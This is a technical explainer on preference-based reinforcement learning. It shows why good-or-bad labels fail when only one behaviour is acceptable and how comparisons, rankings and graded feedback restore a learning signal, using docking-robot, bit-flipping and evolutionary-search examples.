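# Learning from good-or-bad labels when only one behaviour is acceptable, and what graded preferences add

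## Learning from a person's judgements of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner, usually a robot or a computer program, improves by trial and error. In the standard form, a designer specifies in advance a numerical reward for the situations the learner might reach, and the learner looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person called the evaluator instead judges the learner's behaviour, and the learner has to infer from those judgements what the evaluator wants. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this approach to two papers from 2011 and consider it the origin of the human-feedback training that companies later applied to large language models.

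How much a learner can gain from a judgement depends on which answers the evaluator is allowed to give. If she can only say "good" or "bad", and only one exact behaviour counts as good, she will call nearly every attempt "bad", and the learner cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless try. This is a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Finer judgements, which distinguish better failures from worse ones or very good successes from good ones, can make such a search manageable. But they can also keep a learner trying new things long after it should have settled on something good.

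### A robot that has to dock

In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag gave an e-puck, a small mobile robot with a camera, a simplified docking task in which it had to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. They sorted the camera images into 16 states. Fifteen combined five distances to the lights with three directions, and the sixteenth meant no lights were in view. The robot's five actions were standing still, driving forward, driving backward, turning left and turning right.

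A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here it is a table with 16 rows, such as "lights far off and to the left: turn left". Each row can take any of five actions, so there are 5¹⁶ possible tables, or about 153 billion.

A behaviour, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions produced when the robot runs a policy, in this case for 80 time steps. The evaluator sees this sequence but never the policy's table. The same table can produce different runs from the same starting point because the real world is noisy. A small change to a policy can also produce a very different run. For example, a robot that turns right instead of left in a single state may never reach its destination.

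Utility is a number that stands for how much the evaluator likes a behaviour. Nobody tells the learner this number, so it has to estimate it. The docking robot does so by giving each state s a weight w(s) and adding up the weights of the states it passes through, with each step counting 0.95 times as much as the step before:

U = w(s₀) + 0.95·w(s₁) + 0.95²·w(s₂) + …

If the state next to the target had weight 1 and every other state had weight 0, a run that arrived there at step 20 and stayed would have a utility of about 6.8. A run that arrived at step 40 and stayed would have a utility of about 2.2, and one that never arrived would have 0. A reward is calculated the same way, but a designer fixes it beforehand, whereas an estimated utility can change as more judgements come in. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) therefore use separate terms for the two in *A Survey of Preference-Based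 Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

Exploration means trying behaviours to learn about them rather than because they look best. If the evaluator has so far liked runs that head straight for the lights, repeating them is the safe choice. Approaching in an arc is exploration. That run may well be worse, but her answer will help to show whether she cares about the angle of approach.

### Why rely on judgements at all

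For the docking robot, a designer could write a sparse reward, which is 1 for the state next to the target and 0 everywhere else. The robot would then have nothing to guide it until it first reached the target by luck. Michèle Sebag, a computer scientist at Université Paris-Sud, used a treasure hunt in her lectures to illustrate this problem. *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2013) describes a robot wandering where only the treasure carries a reward, a stage captioned "Nothing happens...". Once the robot comes upon the treasure by luck, it can work back along its path and give each position a value based on its distance from the treasure. After that it mostly heads for higher values but sometimes tries something else, and further lucky finds improve the values.

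Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in the lecture *Learning with the human in the loop*, call this case "a Needle in the Haystack optimization problem". The alternative is an informed reward, which also guides the learner along the way, for instance with points for getting closer to the lights. Writing one takes significant expertise in both the task and reinforcement learning. They say that a reward's optimum should correspond to the desired behaviour, and that a learner should be able to find at least an approximate optimum with reasonable effort. A reward on the treasure alone meets the first condition but not the second. An informed reward can meet the second but not the first, since a robot that earns points for facing the lights may sit still and look at them. Wirth and colleagues describe the same difficulty of balancing the definition of the goal against guidance towards it.

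An expert who cannot write a reward may still be able to demonstrate the task, and inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward that would explain the demonstration. Around 2011, neither writing a reward nor demonstrating the task seemed feasible in swarm robotics, where many small and possibly unreliable robots carry out a task together. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) compares the problem to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony achieves a given task. The expert knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, so she can hardly demonstrate one robot's behaviour. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) adds that, for the same reason, she cannot write a reward for the individual robot either. Simulation helped little, because the computation it required grew faster than the size of the swarm and because real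 robots differ from one another through manufacturing tolerances.

The expert could still watch two attempts and say which was more appropriate. According to the 2013 lecture, she is "only required to know whether there is a progress". The 2015 lecture ranks the methods by how much they require of her. Assigning a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a nearly optimal behaviour, then comparing and correcting the learner's attempts, and finally only comparing them. The learner has to do more by itself as the expert provides less.

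The claim about demonstrations is now dated. *Show me what you want* (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to design robot swarms from demonstrations. It also describes an earlier attempt that worked only because somebody had already programmed the complete behaviour to use as the demonstration, a problem close to the 2011 objection. The case for comparisons has held up better. *DAPPER* (2025), which is about teaching skills to robots, still argues that writing a reward takes expert knowledge, while non-experts may be able to compare two videos. It warns, however, that the number of comparisons needed can make learning impractically slow.

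### The feedback loop

The methods differ in detail, but the learner and the evaluator repeat much the same steps. For the docking robot, the steps are as follows.

1. The robot runs a policy for 80 time steps while the evaluator watches.
2. The evaluator judges the run. She activates the robot's front sensors if it was better than the best run so far, the back sensors if it was worse, and the side sensors if it was neither. Then she puts the robot back at its starting position.
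3. The robot revises its estimate of her utility. It holds 50,000 candidate sets of state weights and shifts probability towards those that agree with her answer. If she preferred a run that kept the lights in view, candidates that put a high weight on "nothing in sight" lose ground.
4. The robot picks the next policy to show, and the loop starts again.

The run chosen in step 4 should be good, and the evaluator's answer to it should be useful. For each of the two answers she might give, the docking robot works out the expected utility of the run she would have preferred, then weights the two results by how likely each answer is. The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues was simpler. It took a policy's estimated utility and added a bonus for being unlike the policies already shown, multiplied by an exploration weight that sets how much novelty counts relative to estimated utility.

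The loop is hard to start because it needs policies to compare, and Akrour and colleagues found that policies drawn at random are mostly "quite uninteresting and therefore hard to rank". So they chose the first policy from a random batch for the variety of sensor and motor readings it produced, and chose the second to be as different as possible from the first.

The evaluator's patience limits the number of rankings. According to the 2011 paper, a few dozen to a couple of hundred are acceptable, which is very few compared with 153 billion tables.

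### Kinds of judgement

Take three runs of the docking robot. In run A it spins and loses sight of the lights. In run B it drives halfway and stops. In run C it reaches the right distance but stands at the wrong angle. None of them docks. An evaluator could report on them in any of these ways:

| Kind of judgement | Her answers | What she judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad label | A bad, B bad, C bad | A fixed bar: docked or not |
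| Comparison with the best so far | B better than A, then C better than B | The best earlier run |
| Full ranking | C, then B, then A | All the other runs |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | A 1, B 4, C 8 | A fixed scale |
| Stated strength of preference | B much better than A, C slightly better than B | Another run, with the size of the gap |

A good-or-bad label records whether a behaviour meets a fixed standard of acceptability, whereas a comparison does not depend on that standard. If the evaluator became more lenient and accepted any run that reached the right distance, C's label would change from bad to good, but she would still judge C better than B. That comparison does not show whether C is acceptable, since she may prefer C and still refuse it. Labels imply that any good run is better than any bad one, but they do not rank two bad runs.

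Kaufmann and colleagues make the same distinction between judging a behaviour in isolation and judging it relative to others. An evaluator who judges runs in isolation has to keep her standard consistent across them, whereas one who compares runs can judge each against the other. They report that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings. However, a single comparison conveys little information, and a learner can easily attribute the preference to the wrong feature of the run.

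Rankings give more information but take more effort. In the 2011 method, the expert ranked each new policy against all the earlier ones, so ten policies gave 45 ordered pairs. In the 2012 method, the expert said only whether each new run beat the best so far. This takes nine answers for ten runs, but leaves much of the order among the losing runs unknown. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag estimate that this halves the expert's effort compared with showing her a new pair each time, because she already knows one of the two runs. They acknowledge that the most informative pair may not include the current best run.

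Ratings also give a ranking. If behaviours A, B and C are rated 1, 4 and 8, then C ranks above B and B above A. Wirth and colleagues point out that a ranking does not determine ratings, and they doubt that people can reliably convey the extra information a rating contains. Evaluators who state how strongly they prefer one run to another convey the size of the gap without having to place each run on a fixed scale. The term graded preference covers any judgement that separates more than two levels of quality, whether given as comparisons, ranks or ratings. Comparisons count even though each one allows only two answers, because a series of them can sort behaviours into many levels.

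A label and a plain comparison each have two possible answers, but the learner may gain much more information from one than from the other. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in an answer when two answers were equally likely beforehand, as with the toss of a fair coin. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, hearing that it has landed heads again gives only a small fraction of a bit.

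A few bits can distinguish many possibilities if the questions are well chosen. In the 2015 lecture's example, the game of twenty questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, more than enough for the roughly 100,000 words a player might have in mind. By the same arithmetic, 38 perfectly chosen questions would single out one of the docking robot's 153 billion tables, so a budget of a few dozen judgements is not absurd. Sebag and colleagues also measured feedback in bits. On two simulated test problems, their learner needed about 15 bits to catch up with a learner that had received the best of 1,000 trajectories as a demonstration. That figure counts each comparison as a full bit, the most a two-way answer can convey, but an answer conveys that much only if the learner considered both answers equally likely. When an evaluator calls almost every run bad,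 each judgement conveys much less than a bit on average.

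## Why good-or-bad labels fail when one behaviour is acceptable

Suppose a learner can produce N behaviours, and an evaluator labels exactly one of them "good" and the rest "bad". The learner is told this but not which behaviour is good, and it has no reason to favour any of them. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) describes the same problem as a function that equals 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else.

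### Counting the tries

If the learner never repeats a behaviour, the acceptable one is equally likely to come first, second or anywhere else in the order of trying. The average number of tries is therefore

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

No method does better on average than testing the candidates in random order. A learner can usually improve its search by using earlier answers to choose its next try, but here every answer before the last is "bad", so it would do just as well by fixing the whole order in advance. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys searches in which the only way to learn about a candidate is to test it. For any such problem with N candidates, testing them in random order takes at most (N + 1)/2 tries on average. The needle problem requires that many, so it is as hard as a search of this kind can be.

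A learner that keeps no record of its tries, and picks at random each time, does worse. Let p be the chance that any one try succeeds and E the average number of tries. The learner always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it began:

E = 1 + (1 − p)·E, which gives E = 1/p.

If the evaluator accepts a fraction p of the N behaviours, the average is 1/p. With only one acceptable behaviour, p is 1/N, so the average is N.

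If the robot passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, and the evaluator accepts only one. The learner needs about 512 tries on average if it never repeats a route, and 1,024 if it can. If the evaluator stopped after 200 labels, the learner would have about a 20% chance of having found the accepted route.

### How much a label conveys

The average information in a two-way answer, its entropy, depends only on the probability p that the answer is "good":

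H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

For the first try at the ten junctions, p = 1/1,024.

1. A "good" would convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, since it would settle everything. It has a probability of about 0.00098, so it contributes about 0.0098 bits to the average.
2. A "bad" conveys about 0.0014 bits, since it eliminates one route in 1,024. It is almost certain, so it contributes about 0.0014 bits.
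3. The sum is about 0.011 bits.

The learner needs 10 bits to identify the route. Later answers convey slightly more than the first because fewer routes remain, and when only two are left, the answer conveys a full bit. But after 512 "bad" answers, 512 routes still remain, and the learner has gained only log₂(1,024/512) = 1 bit.

It could have gained that bit from a single question: "Does the right route turn left at the first junction?" Ten yes-or-no questions like this, one per junction, would identify the route, as in the twenty-questions example from Sebag and colleagues. So the trouble with good-or-bad labels here isn't that they are binary. It is that the answer is almost always the same, and that it doesn't show the learner in which direction to move. A route with one wrong turn gets the same "bad" as a route with ten. If the learner happened on one of the ten routes with a single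 wrong turn, it would have no reason to stay nearby. (A judgement that one failed route is better than another would give it such a reason.)

Adding more possible answers would not help by itself. If the evaluator rated routes from 0 to 10 but gave 0 to every route except the right one, the learner would get no more information than from good-or-bad labels. Doerr gives a general lower limit on the number of tests needed to search N options when each test has k possible answers. The limit is log_k N, rounded up, minus one. For two answers and 1,024 routes, that is nine tests, while the needle problem takes about 512. Doerr explains that the limit works best when all k answers are possible and equally likely at every test, which is not true of most searches.

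Having many candidates also doesn't make a search hard if the answers are informative. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. With 20 points there are about a million possible groups, but 190 yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among them. The searcher tests each of the 190 pairs for a connection, works out the largest group from the results, and presents it as test number 191. This count ignores the time needed to work out the group, which may be very long for a large network.

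### Why longer tasks are so much harder

Each extra junction doubles the number of routes. Twenty junctions allow about a million, thirty about a billion and forty about a trillion. With n junctions there are N = 2ⁿ routes, so the average number of tries is again (N + 1)/2, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hillclimber, evolutionary algorithm or ant-colony method can solve the needle problem in less than exponential time on average, however well it is tuned.

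Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same problem with a tree in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts at the top and goes left or right at each step until it reaches an endpoint at the bottom. Only the leftmost endpoint carries a reward, and the expert reaches it by always going left. Going left nine times and then right earns no reward, just like going right ten times. The learner may therefore have to search the whole tree to find any reward.

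In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner may have to search more than once, because the method alternates between guessing a reward and looking for behaviour that earns it. A guess can place a reward on the expert's endpoint and also, wrongly, on another endpoint, and each new guess can start a new search. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, with A possible actions and T steps, the standard algorithms of this kind need at least on the order of Aᵀ interactions on some tasks to come within half of the best achievable value.

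The docking robot has 5⁸⁰ (a 56-digit number) possible sequences of actions over its 80 time steps. Restricting it to policy tables, which allow only one action per state, reduces the search to 153 billion tables, which is still far too many to try.

### The bit-flipping experiment

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test where ordinary learning fails. The learner sees a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and a target string of the same length. Each action flips one bit. Every episode starts with a new random string and a new random target, and lasts n steps. The learner gets a reward of −1 at every step until the string matches the target. If it never matches, every reward in the episode is −1, whether the learner ended one bit away from the target or n bits away.

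The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. It mostly took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. It solved the task only for strings of up to 13 bits.

The limit is so low because chance successes become very rare as the strings get longer. If the learner flips bits without regard to the target, an episode of n steps reaches at most n new strings out of 2ⁿ. At 13 bits, that gives a chance of at most 1 in 630. The paper's training schedule totals 160,000 episodes, so the learner could expect up to about 250 chance successes to learn from. At 40 bits, the chance of even one success in all of training is about 6 in a million, and a thousand times as many episodes would leave it below 1%. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that standard algorithms are bound to fail above 40 bits because they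 will never receive any reward other than −1.

They also argue that rewarding the learner for visiting unfamiliar states would not help, because it already visits many different strings and there are too many to get through.

Their remedy was to reuse each failure as a success at reaching a different target. In a four-bit example with start 0000 and target 1011, the learner flips the second bit, then the third, the fourth and the third again, and ends at 0101. It missed the target, so every reward was −1. But the same four flips would have succeeded if the target had been 0101. So the learner stores the episode twice, once with the real target and once with 0101 in its place, and trains on both copies. At least half of the stored episodes now contain a success. From these successes, the network gradually learns to flip the bits that differ from the target. With this relabelling, the same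 DQN solved strings of up to 50 bits, even though it could have seen only a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁵ possible targets.

The method also worked on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and holding it at a target. The reward again depended only on success or failure. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. A bonus for novel states produced some progress on sliding but none on the others. With relabelling, the algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. Relabelling also helped greatly when the target was the same in every episode, although learning was faster when the targets varied.

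However, relabelling needs two things that an evaluator's label doesn't provide: the target, and a way for the learner to check for itself whether a given state meets a given target. In bit flipping, the learner can see the target string but doesn't know how to reach it. An evaluator who says only "bad" keeps the target hidden. Practice on other targets would teach the learner to reach any string it chose, but it would still have 2ⁿ strings to choose from. The experiment therefore shows how a constant reward stops a learner from learning. Relabelling fixes that particular failure, but it can't find a hidden target.

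Later experiments confirmed the pattern and found limits to relabelling. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, used policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating the reward that follows each one. Without relabelling, their method learned excellent policies at 8 bits but did no better than chance at 16 bits, where adding relabelling allowed it to learn. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported that Rauber and colleagues' relabelling method made no progress at 50 bits, while the 2017 DQN method still did well.

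That paper also replaced the bits with continuous movement. The learner had to bring a point to within 0.1 of a target in a space where each coordinate ran from −1 to 1. The DQN-era relabelling method performed drastically worse as the number of coordinates grew. With two coordinates, the target region covers about 0.8% of the space, and with ten it covers about one part in four trillion.

*Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) added relabelling to a learner that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The amount of relabelling mattered most. The learner did poorly with too few relabelled examples, while with too many, its training reflected its real experience less and became less stable. Four relabelled targets worked best for bit flipping, eight for a maze, and 24 relabelled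 examples for finding equations that fit a table of data. Relabelling only with the final state, the simplest version of the 2017 method, did not work for the bit-flipping learner.

A more obvious remedy is an informed reward, which rises as the learner gets closer to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that this solves bit flipping. But finer feedback can make things worse if it measures the wrong thing. When they tried distance-based rewards on the robot arm, the learner failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest one reason is that such a reward penalises moving the box the wrong way, so an arm that can't yet control the box may learn not to touch it. They add that other researchers had succeeded with more complicated rewards.

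### When the search is easier

The exponential figures describe a worst case. Doerr's measure assumes the best possible search method but the least favourable problem in the class. Swamy and colleagues prove that there are tasks on which the standard algorithms need about Aᵀ interactions, but not how common such tasks are. The result requires that only one behaviour is acceptable, that behaviours don't resemble each other in any useful way, and that there is no hint about where to start. Real tasks often don't meet all of these conditions.

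If the evaluator accepts m of the N behaviours, the average number of tries without repeats falls to (N + 1)/(m + 1), a formula that *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* takes from earlier work. For 1,024 routes:

| Acceptable routes | Average tries, no repeats | Average tries, with repeats | Information in the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512.5 | 1,024 | 0.011 bits |
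| 10 | 93 | 102 | 0.08 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.46 bits |
| 512 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |

The evaluator uses the same two labels in every row. When she accepts a tenth of the routes, her labels work fairly well, and a learner can expect its first success before any evaluator would lose patience.

Many policies can also lead to the same acceptable behaviour. Suppose there is no noise and the docking robot passes through only six of its 16 states on the way to the target. The other ten rows of its table can then contain anything, so 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, different tables produce the same run. The chance that a random table docks in this way is 1 in 5⁶, or 1 in 15,625. That is much better than 1 in 153 billion, but an evaluator who will watch only 200 runs is still very unlikely to see it happen.

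Similarity between behaviours helps when the learner can infer one behaviour's label from another's. Suppose a robot must choose one of 360 headings, a degree apart. If only one exact heading is acceptable, as in the needle problem, each "bad" rules out only the heading tried, and the robot needs about 180 tries on average. If the evaluator accepts anything within 10 degrees of the ideal, 21 headings are acceptable, and random tries without repeats take about 16. But a learner that knows the acceptable headings lie side by side can space its tries 21 degrees apart. It then needs about nine tries on average and never more than 18, because each "bad" rules out 21 possible positions for the ideal heading.

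A general preference for simple explanations is not enough to restore this kind of inference. A learner with that preference cannot disregard needle problems because, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* points out, they are simple to describe. A description needs only a fixed statement that the function has a needle, plus the needle's position, which takes at most 10 bits for 1,024 candidates. A random function that gives each of those candidates a 0 or a 1 would typically take over 1,000 bits to describe.

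The learner may also start close to the target, which leaves far fewer routes to try, even though every failure still gets the same "bad" label. If it knows that its first route has at most one wrong turn out of ten, only 11 routes are possible, and it needs six tries on average. With at most two wrong turns, there are 56 possible routes and it needs about 28 tries.

Starting the learner near the end of a task can help even more. Suppose somebody places it at the tenth and last junction of the right route. It has one turn left to make, and one label is enough to show which way to go, because a "bad" for left means that right is correct. It then starts from the ninth junction, already knowing the final turn, and again needs only one label. Working backwards this way, it learns the whole route from ten labels of one bit each. The labels are still only good or bad, but whoever chose the starting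 points had to know the route.

Demonstrations can supply those starting points. Swamy and colleagues start the learner from states that the expert visited, and prove that the number of interactions then grows polynomially with the task's length instead of exponentially. With this method, however, small errors at each step can add up to a loss that grows with the square of the length. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simpler version for picking up the box, starting half of the training episodes from one recorded state with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. *Back-stepping Experience Replay with Application to Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the fact that flipping a bit twice restores it, so a path leading away from the target also works in reverse. On strings of four, six and eight bits, adding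 these backward steps to a DQN helped more as the strings got longer.

Such starts are often impossible on a physical robot. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where nobody can place the robot in mid-air halfway through. They instead make the learner pessimistic, so it assumes a low value for any action missing from the demonstrations. In their tree the expert never goes right, so the learner rejects every right turn without trying it and goes straight to the leftmost endpoint. This works only because an expert has already shown the way there, which the swarm engineers of 2011 could not do.

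## How comparing unacceptable behaviours restores a signal

The robot at the ten junctions does much better when the evaluator compares routes instead of labelling them. She still accepts only one of the 1,024 routes, but now she watches two and picks the one with more correct turns, even if she would accept neither.

### Ten comparisons

The robot drives any route, then a second one that differs only at the first of the ten junctions. The route with the correct first turn has one more correct turn overall, so the evaluator prefers it. The robot keeps that route, changes the second turn, and does the same for each remaining turn.

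Suppose the correct route is left, right, right, left, right, left, left, right, left, right. At first the robot turns left every time, so five of its ten turns are correct.

1. It changes the first turn to right. The new route has four correct turns and she calls it worse, so the robot goes back to left.
2. It changes the second turn to right. The new route has six correct turns and she calls it better, so the robot keeps it.
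3. It changes the third turn to right, gets seven correct turns and keeps the change.
4. It changes the fourth turn to right, drops to six and goes back to left.

After the remaining six comparisons, the best route has 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 correct turns. The evaluator has seen eleven routes and would have called the first ten "bad".

The turns don't have to matter equally. *A New Framework for the Valuation of Algorithms for Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and colleagues, 2001) gives an upper limit of n + 1 tries for n two-way decisions when quality is a weighted sum of the decisions, even if the learner learns only how the candidates rank. The method above reaches that limit with 11 tries, one for the starting route and one for each of the ten changes.

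Each answer still has only two possible values, but "better" and "worse" are equally likely at an untested junction, so it gives a full bit, compared with about 0.011 bits for the first good-or-bad label. Each comparison halves the number of routes that could be correct, so only one is left after ten answers. By comparing two failed routes, the evaluator reveals whether the right route turns left at the junction being tested.

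Changing one turn at a time also makes the answers easy to use. If the robot changed three turns at once, "better" and "worse" would again be equally likely, so the answer would still convey one bit. But "better" would show only that at least two of the three changes were right. Four combinations of turns would fit that answer, and the robot would have to work out later which one was correct.

Each extra junction adds one comparison, whereas with labels it doubled the search. Forty junctions take 40 comparisons, while labels would take an average of about 550 billion tries. Forty comparisons is within the few dozen to a couple of hundred judgements that the 2011 robot researchers thought an expert would tolerate.

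### What evolutionary search can do with comparisons

The ten-comparison method requires the learner to know what the separate decisions are and to test them in order. Evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidates through random changes and selection, require less. The simplest is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, so called because one parent competes with one child. *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wegener, 2000) describes it as follows.

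1. Start with a random string of n bits. For the robot, each bit is a turn.
2. Make a copy, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, so that one bit flips on average.
3. Keep the copy if it is at least as good as the original. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 2.

The algorithm never needs to know how good a candidate is, only whether the copy is worse than the original. Its theory therefore shows how much a search can gain from comparisons alone. An influential early analysis is Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*. Researchers usually test such algorithms on a few standard functions, three of which differ only in how they grade the failures:

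| Function | Quality of a route | Growth with n | Average tries, 10 turns | Average tries, 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 1 if every turn is correct, otherwise 0 | 1.58·2ⁿ | 1,655 | 1.7 trillion |
| LeadingOnes | Number of correct turns before the first mistake | 0.86·n² | 84 | 1,367 |
| OneMax | Number of correct turns | n log n | At most 80 | At most 465 |

On Needle, every comparison between two failures is a tie, so the algorithm wanders at random. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, derive the exact average for any probability p of flipping a bit:

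E = Σ C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)ʲ), summed over j from 1 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of n. With ten turns and p = 1/10, this gives the 1,655 in the table, over three times the 512.5 of a search without repeats. About a third of the copies flip no bits at all, so the algorithm wastes those tries on the route it already has. Doerr and Kelley credit the first precise estimate to a 1999 paper by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer, the last of whom later worked on the docking robot.

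Search on Needle is slow with any algorithm. Droste and colleagues show that no method does better than this one if it avoids repeats. A comparison between failures provides a signal only when the evaluator prefers some failures to others, and on Needle she considers them all equally bad.

On OneMax, she does have such preferences. Suppose k turns are still wrong. A copy that corrects exactly one of them and leaves everything else alone is an improvement, and Wegener shows that it turns up with probability at least k/(e·n), where e is about 2.72. The average wait is therefore at most e·n/k tries. Adding up the waits for k = n, n − 1 and so on down to 1 gives

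e·n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

which grows like n log n. For ten turns it comes to about 80, even if the robot starts with every turn wrong. The last few corrections take the longest, because most random changes then hit turns that are already right.

An even simpler method, random local search, flips one randomly chosen bit each time. *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity* (2011) notes that this method needs only rankings and also solves OneMax in on the order of n log n tries. For ten turns, it takes about 22 comparisons on average from a random start, rather than ten, because it sometimes tests the same turn again. The paper also reports that n log n is the best possible order for any method that makes each new candidate by altering a single earlier one and treats all positions and both bit values alike. The ten-comparison method is faster because it goes through the junctions in a fixed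 order.

LeadingOnes counts the correct turns before the first mistake. A route that goes wrong at the third junction scores 2, however good the rest of it is. To improve, the algorithm has to flip the wrong turn, which happens with probability 1/n, and leave the earlier ones alone. It has to do this for up to n turns, so the average number of tries grows with n². Droste and colleagues proved this growth rate, and later work found the exact average. Random local search needs somewhat fewer tries, about n²/2. A learner that knows the order of the junctions can again test the turns in that order and finish in ten comparisons. At each step, all the earlier turns are already right, so changing the next one either raises or lowers the score.

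### How fine the grading has to be

An evaluator may notice progress only at certain milestones. Doerr and Kelley study a version of LeadingOnes in which she gives credit for a block of turns only when the whole block is correct, and only if all earlier blocks are correct too. Within a block the search is a small needle problem. For a route with 100 junctions, their formula for long strings gives roughly these averages for the (1+1) algorithm:

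| Turns per block | Average tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Giving credit in blocks of five turns takes only about three times as many runs as giving credit for every turn. With blocks of ten, a computer could still finish the search, though a person could not watch that many runs. So coarse grading can recover most of the signal lost in the needle problem, provided each milestone is close enough to the last for the learner to reach it by chance.

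On OneMax, feedback finer than a comparison can reduce the number of tries by only a logarithmic factor, which is small compared with the reduction from 2ⁿ to n. Suppose an evaluator reports the exact number of correct turns, as in two-colour Mastermind. Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, explain that the best methods then need on the order of n/log n tries. A learner that receives only a ranking of all its tries can achieve the same order. If the learner remembers only its current route and learns only whether each new one is better, equal or worse, it needs at least on the order of n tries, and Doerr and Lengler construct a method that achieves this with any chosen probability of success below one. The 2011 robot method, which uses full rankings, could therefore learn more per run than the 2012 method, which compares each run only with the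 best so far, but the possible saving is only this logarithmic factor.

### Learning a utility from rankings

Changing even one row of the docking robot's policy table may change its behaviour a lot. The preference-based methods of 2011 and 2012 therefore use comparisons to estimate how much the evaluator would like runs she has not seen.

They describe each run by its features. In APRIL, the 2012 method, Akrour and colleagues group similar combinations of sensor and motor readings into states and record the fraction of the run spent in each. The estimated utility of a run is a weighted sum of these fractions. For a simplified version of the docking runs A, B and C, the features might be as follows:

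| Run | Nothing in view | Lights halfway | Lights close, wrong angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The evaluator prefers B to A and C to B. Each answer is a ranking constraint, which requires the weights to give the preferred run the higher utility. B spends 0.8 more of its time than A with the lights halfway and 0.8 less with nothing in view, so "lights halfway" must have a higher weight than "nothing in view". Likewise, her preference for C over B implies that "lights close" has a higher weight than "lights halfway". The robot can now predict that she would prefer C to a run it has never shown her, split 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 between the three states.

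To choose one set of weights w, both methods solve a standard optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + K·Σξᵢ, subject to w·(better run) − w·(worse run) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i.

The first term keeps the weights small. The constraints require a gap of at least 1 between the two runs in each comparison. If the weights cannot produce this gap for an answer, ξᵢ measures the shortfall and K sets how heavily it is penalised, so one such answer doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

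### Choosing what to show next

Many weights usually fit the answers. APRIL uses all of them, a set called the version space. In the example, only the order of the runs matters, so the robot can set the weight of "nothing in view" to 0 and the weight of "lights close" to 1. The weight v of "lights halfway" can then be anything between 0 and 1. The utility of C, the best run so far, is 0.6 + 0.4v.

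Suppose the robot next shows the evaluator run D, which spends 0.2 of its time with nothing in view and 0.8 close to the lights. D has a utility of 0.8, so she should prefer D if v is below 0.5 and C if v is above 0.5. If all values of v are equally likely, her answer rules out half of them and gives the robot one bit of information. The robot would learn nothing from comparing C with a run that is worse than C for every possible v.

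Splitting the version space in half is the ideal in ordinary active learning, where a learner chooses its questions in order to find the right hypothesis. But the robot wants a good run, and it needs accurate weights only as a means to that. APRIL therefore starts from a measure called the expected utility of selection. For a candidate run u, the best run so far u\* and the version space W, it is

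EUS(u) = E[max(w·u, w·u\*)], averaged over the weights w in W.

The maximum appears because the robot keeps whichever run the evaluator prefers. Splitting W into the weights W⁺ for which u is better and the weights W⁻ for which u\* is better gives

EUS(u) = E over W⁺ of w·u + E over W⁻ of w·u\*,

where each part counts in proportion to its probability. For run D, the two halves contribute as follows:

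- If v is below 0.5, the robot keeps D, with utility 0.8. This half contributes 0.40.
- If v is above 0.5, it keeps C, whose utility averages 0.9 over those values. This half contributes 0.45.

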